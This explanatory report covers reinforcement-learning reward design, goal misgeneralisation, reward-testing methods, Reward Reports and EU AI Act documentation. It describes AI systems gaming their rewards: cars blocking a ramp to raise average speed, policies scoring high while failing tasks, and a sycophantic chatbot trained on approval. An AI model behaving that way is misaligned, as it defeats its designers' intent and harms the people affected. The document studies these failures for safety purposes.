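Gilbert and colleagues accept much of this in an appendix, where they write that the risks are relevant to "all machine learning deployments". Their remaining distinction is that reinforcement learning searches for actions. The health program inherited a gap between cost and need from existing records. A system rewarded for keeping costs low could learn to widen that gap, for instance by scheduling appointments when expensive patients tend not to come.

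### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Reading the specification also has limits, because a program can learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the program stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what the designer rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles skilfully on the way.

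The same thing could happen to a car trained in a simulator where pedestrians cross only at marked crossings. A policy that gives way to people would earn the same return there as one that gives way at crossings. Even if the reward included a sound penalty for hitting pedestrians, the fault would appear only when somebody stepped into the road elsewhere.

Alex Turner makes a more general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). People often talk as though a trained program wants reward. Turner points out that reward is part of the training process, where it strengthens whatever led up to it. In the simplest policy gradient method, the change to the policy's adjustable numbers θ after an action a in situation s is proportional to

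G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and the return G determines how far to move. In the usual set-up, the policy never receives G as an observation. If engineers deleted the reward function after training, the car would drive the same way. So engineers can't tell from the reward function what goal the trained policy pursues.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to infer a policy's goals directly from its reward, but the reward still matters. Training on average speed repeatedly led to a blocked on-ramp, regardless of what goals we attribute to the policy.

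Gilbert and colleagues also have a partial answer, since the task specification includes the training environment as well as the reward. Somebody chose to put every coin at the right-hand end of the level, and a reviewer could have questioned that choice. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. But a realistic driving simulator contains thousands of such regularities, and no reviewer could list them all.

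Testing behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is a better way to find this kind of fault than reading the design. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. An image classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and it will have high accuracy on typical photos but fail on a photo of a cow on a beach.

### Longer tests and wider measures

A defender of output checks could reply, largely correctly, that the car audit was a bad one, and that the problem would have been obvious if the auditor had run the traffic for an hour and counted the queue. Researchers ran policies and measured the results, which is how they discovered the blocked on-ramp and the Manchester traffic signal that neglected pedestrians.

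These successes needed a measure separate from the one in use, such as pedestrians' waiting time in Manchester. A tester who put one of the cautious cars on a simulated motorway for a year would find no queue, because the harm depends on how many cars there are, not how long the test runs.

The simulator is also a design choice. Distelzweig and colleagues trained cars among copies of themselves, and those cars caused far more collisions in recorded human traffic. Exogenous feedback is even harder to simulate, because someone has to guess how people will change their habits. If the simulated drivers never learn to cut in front of a cautious car, the test can't show what happens when real drivers do.

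Gilbert and colleagues don't dispute the value of testing. For systems with several learning agents, they want designers to specify the number, types and range of the simulated environments, so that regulators can check what the agents have learned. Both their proposal and the defence of testing therefore need someone to decide in advance whose interests the test should measure. The specification is one place to look for people who have been left out.

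### Systems that learn only in part

The argument might seem premature if few deployed systems learn everything by reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues conceded in 2022 that traditional engineering still dominated in the physical world, citing Boston Dynamics, whose legged robots relied on careful modelling by control engineers. Most websites combined supervised predictions with hand-written rules. Reinforcement learning has spread since then, but the self-driving companies that mention it generally describe it as one of several training stages.

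The white paper argues that a company can carry out the reinforcement learning loop by hand, which it calls "human-driven RL". Engineers deploy a model, watch a metric such as viewing time, keep the changes that raise it and discard the rest. The metric acts as the reward, and the engineers take the place of the learning algorithm. Twitter's feed worked much like this, with weights that its staff could adjust.

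The comparison is useful, but human judgment makes a difference. An engineer who sees that a change has raised viewing time by promoting deceptive videos can reject it, whereas a learning algorithm will keep it unless the reward penalizes such videos. Gilbert and colleagues agree that human decisions about how to use a prediction can reduce reward hacking, especially if someone monitors the system continually. People are worse at noticing slow changes or harm to those who don't use the product.

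Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, with no new trial and error. Gilbert and colleagues consider such a policy less prone to reward hacking, because it can't explore to find new ways to exploit the reward, but more vulnerable to changes in the world since the data was recorded. For example, a driving policy trained on last year's roads may avoid reward hacking but still handle this year's roadworks badly.

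### Kind or degree

Several methods fall between a model that makes a single prediction and a program that learns continually on the road. The appendix to the white paper describes most of them. The table shows which feedback each method takes into account.

| Method | Does it learn from the results of its own choices? | Does it model how its choices change what comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, trained once | No | No |
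| Online learning, which updates a prediction as data arrive | Weakly | No |
| Contextual bandit, which tries actions such as showing an advert and keeps what works | Yes | No |
| Repeated retraining in performative prediction | Yes | Yes, one step ahead |
| Offline reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Online reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |

Risks in the task definition can arise in any row of the table, even the first, where the health program had a harmful target. A "no" in the last column doesn't guarantee safety either. A contextual bandit that chooses adverts can't plan to change people's tastes over several months, which rules out some manipulative strategies. But its adverts may still change those tastes, and nothing in its design would detect the change.

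Reinforcement learning therefore differs from the rest of machine learning in degree, though the difference can be large. A program that searches over sequences of actions can discover a strategy like blocking a ramp, which a model that only predicts cannot. The more policies the program can search, the more fully it may exploit an error in its reward. A larger search also makes the harm more likely to fall outside the individual decisions an auditor reviews, on drivers further back or people who use the road next year.

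The label "reinforcement learning" also doesn't determine how much scrutiny a system needs. A learned thermostat in one house has all three kinds of feedback and can do little harm, while a one-off prediction of medical costs kept many people from getting care. A regulator would learn more by asking what happens after each decision, and to whom, than by asking which branch of machine learning the developer used.

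## Testing a reward function before relying on it

Most designers look for faults in a reward function by training a policy on it, watching the result and adjusting the function. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Knox and colleagues heard the same from driving researchers and suspect that the practice is common in many other fields.

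Trial and error catches blatant faults. The Interstate 24 team, for example, discovered that its early rewards made cars crash. But a trained policy depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so watching the policy tests both at once.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues measured how much this matters in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another, and a program has 200 steps to move, eat or drink. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The program is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

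The researchers trained programs on 5,196 of these rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the programs stayed fed. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on the ranking of a smaller set of 107 rewards. Over 5,000 runs, one reward produced 232,055 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

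A company that replaces its learning algorithm therefore can't assume that its old reward will still work, even if nobody has touched the formula.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The policy that maximized the reward was correct for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier, adjacent layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is rather strict, since it includes algorithms the participants had not chosen. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted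 one that scored 1,031.

The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. A program that stands at the water and drinks earns 0.3 at every step. Suppose it instead walks nine steps to the food and, with luck, arrives before it gets thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 from ten steps of eating, and −9 on the walk back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

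The participants could have avoided these problems, because every algorithm available to them could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step on which the agent was fed. Yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

On a grid this small, the researchers could closely approximate the best policy for each reward. Nobody can do that for a city's traffic, and if an algorithm is too weak to find the best policy for a bad reward, the flaw in the reward may go unnoticed. In the on-ramp simulation, the small networks merged without blocking the ramp, even though the reward favoured blocking it.

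### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

Another approach is to skip the training and check whether the reward ranks recorded runs in the order that people would. The break-even test does this for arriving, crashing and staying parked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to any number of runs, or trajectories, with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the runs, their returns under the reward give a second ranking, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

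σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

This invented example uses five drives on a 10 km route. The true reward is 1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. The plain bonus adds one point per kilometre. The safe bonus adds the same points but subtracts them at the end of the run.

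| Drive | Person's rank | Return with plain bonus | Return with safe bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Arrives 20 minutes late | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Stays parked | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes at low speed after 2 km | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Crashes at high speed after 8 km | 5 | 7 | −1 |

Five drives make ten pairs. With the plain bonus, six pairs agree, one is tied and three are reversed, because both crashes score higher than staying parked and the worse crash scores higher than the milder one. The coefficient is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. With the safe bonus, eight pairs agree and two are tied, so the coefficient is 8/√(10 × 8), or 0.89. The ties show that the reward has no term for lateness or for how bad a crash is.

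Muslimani and colleagues proved that safe shaping never changes the coefficient, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same situation or mix of situations. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to separate safe shaping from the rest of the formula before using the coefficient.

A reward function can have a high coefficient and still have a serious fault. Under the reward that scored 0.89, one crash per successful trip is acceptable, and no one could tell this from the five drives, so the list has to include gambles as well as single drives. In an example from the same paper, arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so it ranks above a parked car, although most people would rather stay parked. This reverses one of the six pairs and lowers the coefficient to 0.67. The coefficient would fall by the same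 amount if the reversed pair were two slightly different ways of parking.

The choice of runs matters as much. A list of ordinary merges would make average speed look like a good reward, because no car in them blocks the ramp. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied runs from programs partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, ranking 12 runs gave coefficients close to those from ranking 1,200.

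In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners were asked several times to choose the better of two reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the formulas alone and 93% of the time with the coefficients as well. The "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficients came from the task's own score, so no one had to produce or debate a ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues set a harder problem in their follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). They asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights so that a simulated spacecraft would land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better run in each of 148 pairs of clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Policies trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test flights, compared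 with 20% for the second group.

The gap is large, but the groups are very small. A group of five can average 20% with the reported standard error of 20 points only if one person's reward landed the craft nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. One more person with a successful reward would have doubled that group's average. Tuning also remained slow with the coefficient, taking about 44 adjustments per person compared with 50 without it.

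Comparisons can also set the weights directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task, derives the reward's terms from its objectives, and then uses people's answers to narrow the range of acceptable weights. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, and a crash is worth −c. If somebody would rather stay parked than take a trip with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash, then 0.999 − 0.001c must be below zero, so c must be greater than 999.

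### Searching for situations that expose a fault

All of these comparisons depend on somebody having thought of the revealing case. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for those situations. Their model of the designer is

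P(written reward | true reward, design setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the design setting, and β is how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this round and gives a probability for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that encounters lava when its designer expected only dirt and grass. Because the design setting contained no lava, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The written reward is therefore no evidence of how the designer values lava, and the robot should treat that value as unknown.

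The robot's next move depends on how it handles the uncertainty. Suppose each step scores −1, the detour takes nine steps, and the short cut takes five and crosses one patch of unfamiliar ground that could be worth +6, 0 or −6. On average the short cut scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises the average score drives across. In the worst case the short cut scores −11, so a cautious robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the cautious rule, and their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector. They acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold.

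The method did less well when a classifier first sorted the ground into known types, because the inference then relied on the classifier's output, which is not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are random and that the written reward works reasonably well where the designer tested it. In Hungry Thirsty, the errors followed a pattern, and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layout.

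*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same model to find the designer's mistakes before deployment. The program keeps a large set of candidate rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. It computes what the car would do under each candidate in many scenes, then shows the designer the scene that should narrow down the candidates most. The designer revises the reward to handle that scene, and the process repeats.

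The program chooses the scene with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the true reward. With four equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A scene in which all four cars behave identically would provide no information. If two cars would overtake and two would wait, the designer's reaction would rule out half the candidates, a gain of 1 bit.

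He and Dragan tested this on a simplified car that has to reach the left-hand lane among traffic cones and other vehicles. Fourteen robotics experts from their institution revised rewards over four rounds, using scenes the program chose, scenes picked at random, or the scenes with the most obstacles close to the car. In new scenes, the rewards revised using the program's choices led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

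Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it narrowly missed something without breaking any of the seven scoring rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

Designers may also find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment than one reward for all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared the two approaches, and He and Dragan cite it as evidence for this. Their own program accepts either kind of reward.

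### Repairing a reward with feedback

Once somebody has found a fault, the designer still has to remove it without creating another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + g

where g is a neural network that gives a number for each step. In every round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human driving. Somebody picks the better run in each pair, and g changes to fit the answers.

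In the invented on-ramp example, the blocked ramp scores 26.7 on average speed and ordinary merging scores 24.9. A person prefers the merging, so the correction, g, has to close a gap of 1.8. It could add reward to the merging run or subtract it from the blocked one. Adding it would also reward the reference policy's mistakes, so the method favours subtracting. Where the written reward already matches the person's preference, the method keeps g close to zero.

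They tested the method on the on-ramp, epidemic and insulin tasks and on a small gardening puzzle. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. The on-ramp result was the weakest, because there was no round in which the method had a statistically significant advantage over all the alternatives. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

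In these experiments, a program stood in for the person and sampled its answers according to the true reward, because asking experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. Real people are less consistent, and some would miss a car waiting on a ramp at the edge of the screen. The repair can also stop working with longer training. In the insulin task, the true reward eventually fell again, although it did not in the traffic and epidemic tasks.

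### Rewards written by language models

Much of the trial and error is now automatic. A language model can write a reward function as a short program, and systems such as Eureka build a loop around it:

1. The model reads a description of the task and proposes several rewards.
2. The system checks that the code runs.
3. It trains a policy on each reward.
4. It judges the policies by a score, or by showing video frames to another model.
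5. It keeps the best reward and gives the model feedback for the next round.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems on a common benchmark called BIRD. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight proposed rewards passed the code checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

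*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from two such systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks for robot hands. Of Eureka's rewards, 21.2% gave no useful signal, and 10.4% led to policies that earned a high reward while failing the task. For URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. The first kind of failure is easy to notice because the robot learns nothing, but the second looks like success on the training curve.

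Quick checks before training haven't helped much. BIRD tried rejecting any reward that did not score a scripted expert higher than a random policy, but this rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Each reward's distance from the benchmark's own hand-written one also had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy did. Close resemblance to a trusted reward is therefore weak evidence that a new one will produce good behaviour.

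The reward used to judge trained policies can also be faulty. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it moved as they would expect. In the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but the robots flailed, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the fault was in the reference reward, which people had written.

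In a separate task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, and on these care tasks the raters' judgments of whether the robot had succeeded correlated only weakly (0.36) with the benchmark score.

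Two raters, both authors of the paper, are too few to settle what counts as natural. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had finished its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). The humanoid result is more reliable than those correlations indicate, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings in that category were at the bottom of the scale. The force in the scratching task doesn't depend on the raters' judgment.

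Replacing the human raters with a model makes the check cheaper but less reliable on the best policies, where accuracy matters. On poor policies, the judge, Claude Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark score as people were. On the best ones, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until a person noticed.

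### What a reviewer may lack

The eight sanity checks need little more than the reward formula and a few sample runs. Anomaly detectors need a trusted policy. The other methods need more, which an outside reviewer may not have.

| Method | Trained policies | Simulator | Judgement of what is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | One for each attempt | Usually | The designer's own |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | None, if recorded runs exist | Only to produce varied runs | A ranking of a dozen or so runs |
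| Inverse reward design | None | A model of the design setting and of the new one | None beyond the written reward |
| Assisted reward design | None, if the program can plan directly | Yes, with realistic scenes | A revised reward for each scene |
| Reward repair | One per round, plus a reference policy | Yes | Many comparisons between runs |
| Language-model loop | 40 per search in most BIRD runs | Yes | A trusted score or a reliable judge |

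Some of these gaps come from a lack of money or access. A company could lend a regulator its simulator. Inverse reward design mainly needs a record of the situations the designer had in mind, which costs almost nothing to keep. Computing is a bigger obstacle for assisted reward design, because the program has to plan a drive for every candidate reward in every scene. With 500 candidates and 1,000 scenes, it has to plan half a million drives for each question to the designer.

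It is harder to get people to agree on what is better. With the four signal plans for the main road and side street, giving the side street a green light more often shortens the wait for its drivers and lengthens it for main-road drivers, so the two groups rank the plans in opposite orders. A reward for low average delay has a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.67 with the side-street drivers' ranking and −0.67 with the main-road drivers'. Any reward that agreed perfectly with one group would score −1 with the other. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work, so for now somebody has to decide whose ranking to use before calculating the coefficient.

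## What a design review before deployment would examine

A review before deployment starts with documents. Testing a reward function requires a simulator, trained policies or people's judgements, and a reviewer can't tell which tests to ask for without knowing what the designer decided. The table lists what a reviewer would ask for and a failure each request could catch.

| Request | Failure it could catch |
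|---|---|
| The full specification, including weights, observations, actions and simulator | A signal controller that can't let pedestrians cross, because the designers removed that stage |
| Alternatives the designer rejected, with reasons | Average speed chosen over commute time because it is easier to measure |
| People the system affects but doesn't measure | Drivers who queue behind the last car in the fuel calculation |
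| Horizon | A chatbot trained on immediate approval, which flatters its users |
| End conditions | Simulated cars that crash to escape further penalties |
| Trade-offs the weights imply | A driving reward that accepts one crash per 15 km |
| Measures kept out of the reward | A product test that uses the same thumbs-up clicks as the training |
| Triggers for a new review | A larger network that blocks the ramp where smaller ones merged |

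A reviewer needs the full reward specification because each part affects what the others mean. The size of a crash penalty, for example, means little without the conditions that end an episode. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely left out part of the specification.

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to record the features and reward measures they considered and rejected. Suppose the designer of the merging controller had written, "We considered commute time but chose average speed, which we can measure at every step." The reviewer could then ask when the two measures would disagree. One case is when a car never finishes its journey.

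To find people the designer left out, a reviewer can check who is affected by the system but not counted in each term of the reward. The Interstate 24 reward counts the fuel of 25 vehicles, so the reviewer would ask how the system affects vehicles outside that group. The reviewer would also check the time horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 200 milliseconds, a queue that forms five minutes later counts for less than a millionth of its full weight, so penalizing such queues would hardly affect what the system does now.

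Some measures should stay out of the reward so that they remain an independent check, although the reward then gives the system no incentive to improve on them. Even a measure left out of the reward can lose its independence if engineers train twenty versions and keep whichever scores best on it. The reviewer should therefore ask how the company chose the final version as well as how it trained it.

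### Reward Reports

Most of these requests appear in a template that Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, developed from the white paper. The designer starts a Reward Report before deployment and keeps updating it afterwards. The report has six sections, and the right-hand column shows the paper's entries for an imaginary traffic system in California.

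| Section | What the designer records | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The state transport department, Caltrans, runs it from January 2021 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, measures inside and outside the reward, known failures | Reduce stop-and-go waves at a freeway exit |
| Institutional interface | Agencies, other affected groups, explanations, ways to object | Oakland and Berkeley can contest its performance every six weeks |
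| Implementation | Reward, observations, algorithm, data, limitations | A small neural network with a discount factor of 0.999 |
| Evaluation | Test environment, results, how far they carry over, required standards | Traffic conditions before the system arrived are the benchmark |
| System maintenance | Review dates, triggers for an extra review, a log of changes | Six versions in eight months |

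The Reward Report template builds on two older kinds of document, datasheets and model cards. A datasheet explains why a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card lists a trained model's recommended uses, main test results and known ethical problems. A Reward Report describes the optimisation problem, so a designer can begin one before a model exists.

The white paper argues that model cards are mainly useful to other engineers because they describe a component, such as a face detector, that somebody could reuse in many products. A reward for smoothing traffic at one exit is a much poorer guide to what would happen at another, so each deployment needs its own report.

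Gilbert and colleagues think that issuing a new model card after every update would not be enough. A series of cards would record how test results changed, but not why the designers chose to optimise one thing over another or what evidence would change their minds. The changelog is meant to record this reasoning as well. At each revision, the designers compare what happened with what they had expected and write down what they expect from the next change.

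### A hypothetical report on smoothing traffic

The worked example uses Project Flow, a research platform for training traffic controllers in simulation. The imagined system manages the exit from State Route 24 to Telegraph Avenue, on the border of Oakland and Berkeley. Automated cars that approach the exit subscribe to a central controller, which recommends lanes and accelerations to them. The cars can deviate from its advice. At each step the controller receives

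r = ‖v_des‖ − ‖v_des − v‖ − α Σ max(h_max − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic, v_des is the desired speed of 25 m/s, and hᵢ is the time gap between automated car i and the vehicle ahead. If the gap is under h_max, which is one second, the controller receives a penalty scaled by α = 0.1. The constant at the front rewards longer runs, because a collision ends a run early.

If the average speed v is below the target, the first two terms of the formula come to 25 − (25 − v), which is v. In slow traffic, the reward is therefore average speed minus a penalty for following too closely. Average speed is also the proxy that led to the blocked on-ramp.

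Reviewers can use the weights to calculate how much gain in one term offsets a penalty in another. If ten automated cars each follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the total reward rises if this increases the average speed by more than 0.5 m/s. At 25 m/s, a half-second gap is 12.5 metres.

A review would also examine how much crash risk the controller could take on for extra speed without lowering its expected reward. A steady average of 20 m/s yields a discounted reward of 20 ÷ 0.001 = 20,000. Suppose the controller could reach 21 m/s with a probability q of a crash at each step, leaving gaps long enough to avoid the penalty. Its expected discounted reward would be 21 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999q), which equals 20,000 when q is about 0.00005, or one crash per 20,000 steps. At 0.2 seconds per step, that is roughly one crash every 67 minutes. A reviewer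 could calculate this unreported figure from the published numbers, and would presumably ask for a larger crash penalty.

The changelog is the most instructive part of the example. Gilbert and colleagues invented the following history:

- In October 2020, the designers draft the report from simulations alone.
- In January 2021, the trial begins. Caltrans and the two cities agree to meet, and to retrain the system, every six weeks.
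- In February, the system does worse on the road than in simulation. The engineers decide that the simulated stretch was too short for realistic waves to form, and extend it from 500 to 800 metres.
- On 1 April, Caltrans reports that the system holds back diesel vehicles near the exit. The agencies add diesel throughput and congestion to the measures they monitor, but leave the reward alone because accidents and complaints haven't risen.
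- On 15 May, officials note a significant fall in both diesel measures and make no other substantial change.
- On 12 June, the cities call an emergency meeting. Residents have complained of noise and pollution from diesel vehicles driving through their streets to avoid the exit. The agencies set up a taskforce and add the drivers and the residents to the list of affected groups.

The February change lengthens the road but leaves the planning horizon the same, although the authors describe it as a longer horizon. The discount factor stays at 0.999, so reward two and a half minutes away still counts for about half as much as immediate reward, and reward ten minutes away for about 5%.

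Officials used the log to connect the June complaints with what Caltrans had noticed in April. The new measures had already changed by May, but officials couldn't use the log to decide when to act because nobody had set a threshold and one of the measures was ambiguous. Less diesel congestion at the exit looks like success unless somebody also counts lorries on the residential streets, which residents did before the agencies.

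### The stopped merging car

A review of the merging controller would have had a good chance of catching the stopped car, but only if the reviewer had done more than read the reward. The table shows why by applying the sample reward, without the penalty for short gaps, to 20 main-road cars and one ramp car. The flowing traffic is the same as in the earlier invented example. In the congested traffic, the main-road cars travel at 15 m/s if the ramp car merges at 12 m/s, and at 18 m/s if it stops.

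| Traffic | Ramp car | Average speed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing | Merges | 24.9 m/s | 24.9 |
| Flowing | Stops | 26.7 m/s | 23.3 |
| Congested | Merges | 14.9 m/s | 14.9 |
| Congested | Stops | 17.1 m/s | 17.1 |

The 25 m/s target discourages blocking the ramp when traffic flows well, because exceeding the target lowers the reward. In congestion, when the controller would be useful, blocking the ramp increases the reward. The gap penalty doesn't prevent this, because a stationary car never reaches the vehicle ahead and so has an infinite time gap.

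A reviewer who thought to try a stopped car could do this arithmetic in ten minutes, but thinking of that case is harder. Gilbert and colleagues list two known failures for their system, the short simulated road and the treatment of diesel vehicles, but not the stopped car. Even on the much simpler task of choosing between two rewards, the practitioners whom Muslimani and colleagues tested often picked the worse one when they had only the formulas.

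The measures outside the reward are a better safeguard. The sample report includes the longest time any vehicle spends in the controlled area, so a car stuck on the ramp for the whole run would stand out. This works only if the area includes the ramp and the software counts vehicles that are still there when the run ends. Software that records a vehicle's time only when it leaves would miss the stuck car.

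The timing of the review also matters. Only the larger neural networks blocked the ramp, so a review of a small prototype would have missed the problem. The sample report's triggers for a new review include collisions, new kinds of vehicle, changes in the law and staff changes at the public works departments. They don't include a larger neural network or a different learning algorithm. The research on merging cars suggests adding network size, and Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest adding the learning algorithm.

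### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that companies or regulators use Reward Reports. The project's website presents the idea as a proposal with many open questions, advertises for interns to help develop it and names no organisation that has adopted it. A Reward Reports workshop at a conference on reinforcement learning invited participants to try out and criticise the template. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the template, covers it in a Hugging Face course unit, *Brief introduction to RL documentation*. The 2023 paper *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* discusses Reward Reports as a way to follow systems after deployment.

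The authors also wrote three reports on real systems, which show how much a report depends on access to information about the system. The fullest is on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, who had published its history from 1997 to 2015. Its ranking score is 0.9 times a film's rank by predicted rating plus 0.1 times its rank by recent popularity. A reviewer could ask whether films near the top attract more ratings and so stay near the top. According to the report, the site's data are too coarse to detect such effects.

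The report on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot has larger gaps, although Meta's team helped with it. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and its designers had not specified what would prompt an updated report. In the report on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the authors had to enter "Not documented" for engineering tricks and left the space for limitations blank.

*Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that providers should at least disclose whether each mode of a chatbot optimises for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. It also recommends that they report whether a new release is more affirming than the last one in the same scenarios. Such a record would have been useful to OpenAI before its sycophantic update.

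### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to document an objective. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems will have to prepare technical documentation, and the contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, include "what the system is designed to optimise for". The documentation must also cover:

- the main design choices, with the reasoning and assumptions behind them;
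- why the performance measures are appropriate;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk;
- changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

The documentation required by Annex IV of the EU AI Act overlaps with much of a Reward Report, but a company could comply and still leave out a good deal. Annex IV doesn't mention rejected rewards, discount factors or end conditions. It requires companies to describe trade-offs only in the technical solutions they adopt to meet the Act's requirements, so the documentation might not show how the reward weighs crashes against progress. The design section must address the people on whom the company intends to use the system. Drivers queued behind an automated car are not obviously among them, though the section on risks could cover them if the queue endangers somebody.

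According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Traffic control can fall into the stand-alone group, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the management of road traffic. The amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component", which, according to a recital published on EUR-Lex, should cover only AI that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. A signal controller that keeps pedestrians waiting for 14 minutes is hard to classify, because the wait itself is an inconvenience, but people who give up and cross on red are in danger.

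Cars are mostly outside these rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in motor vehicles and certain other products with their own approval systems, and the documentation duty isn't one of them. The European Commission's *Article 109* instead amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for automated vehicles. Whether a carmaker ever has to document its reward function will depend on those rules.

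### Safety cases and product liability

Rules for automated vehicles generally require the vehicle to be safe but let the company decide how to show it. One common way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The company might start from the claim that its car is acceptably safe on certain city streets, then divide this into claims about detecting pedestrians, braking in time and stopping safely after a fault, each of which needs its own evidence.

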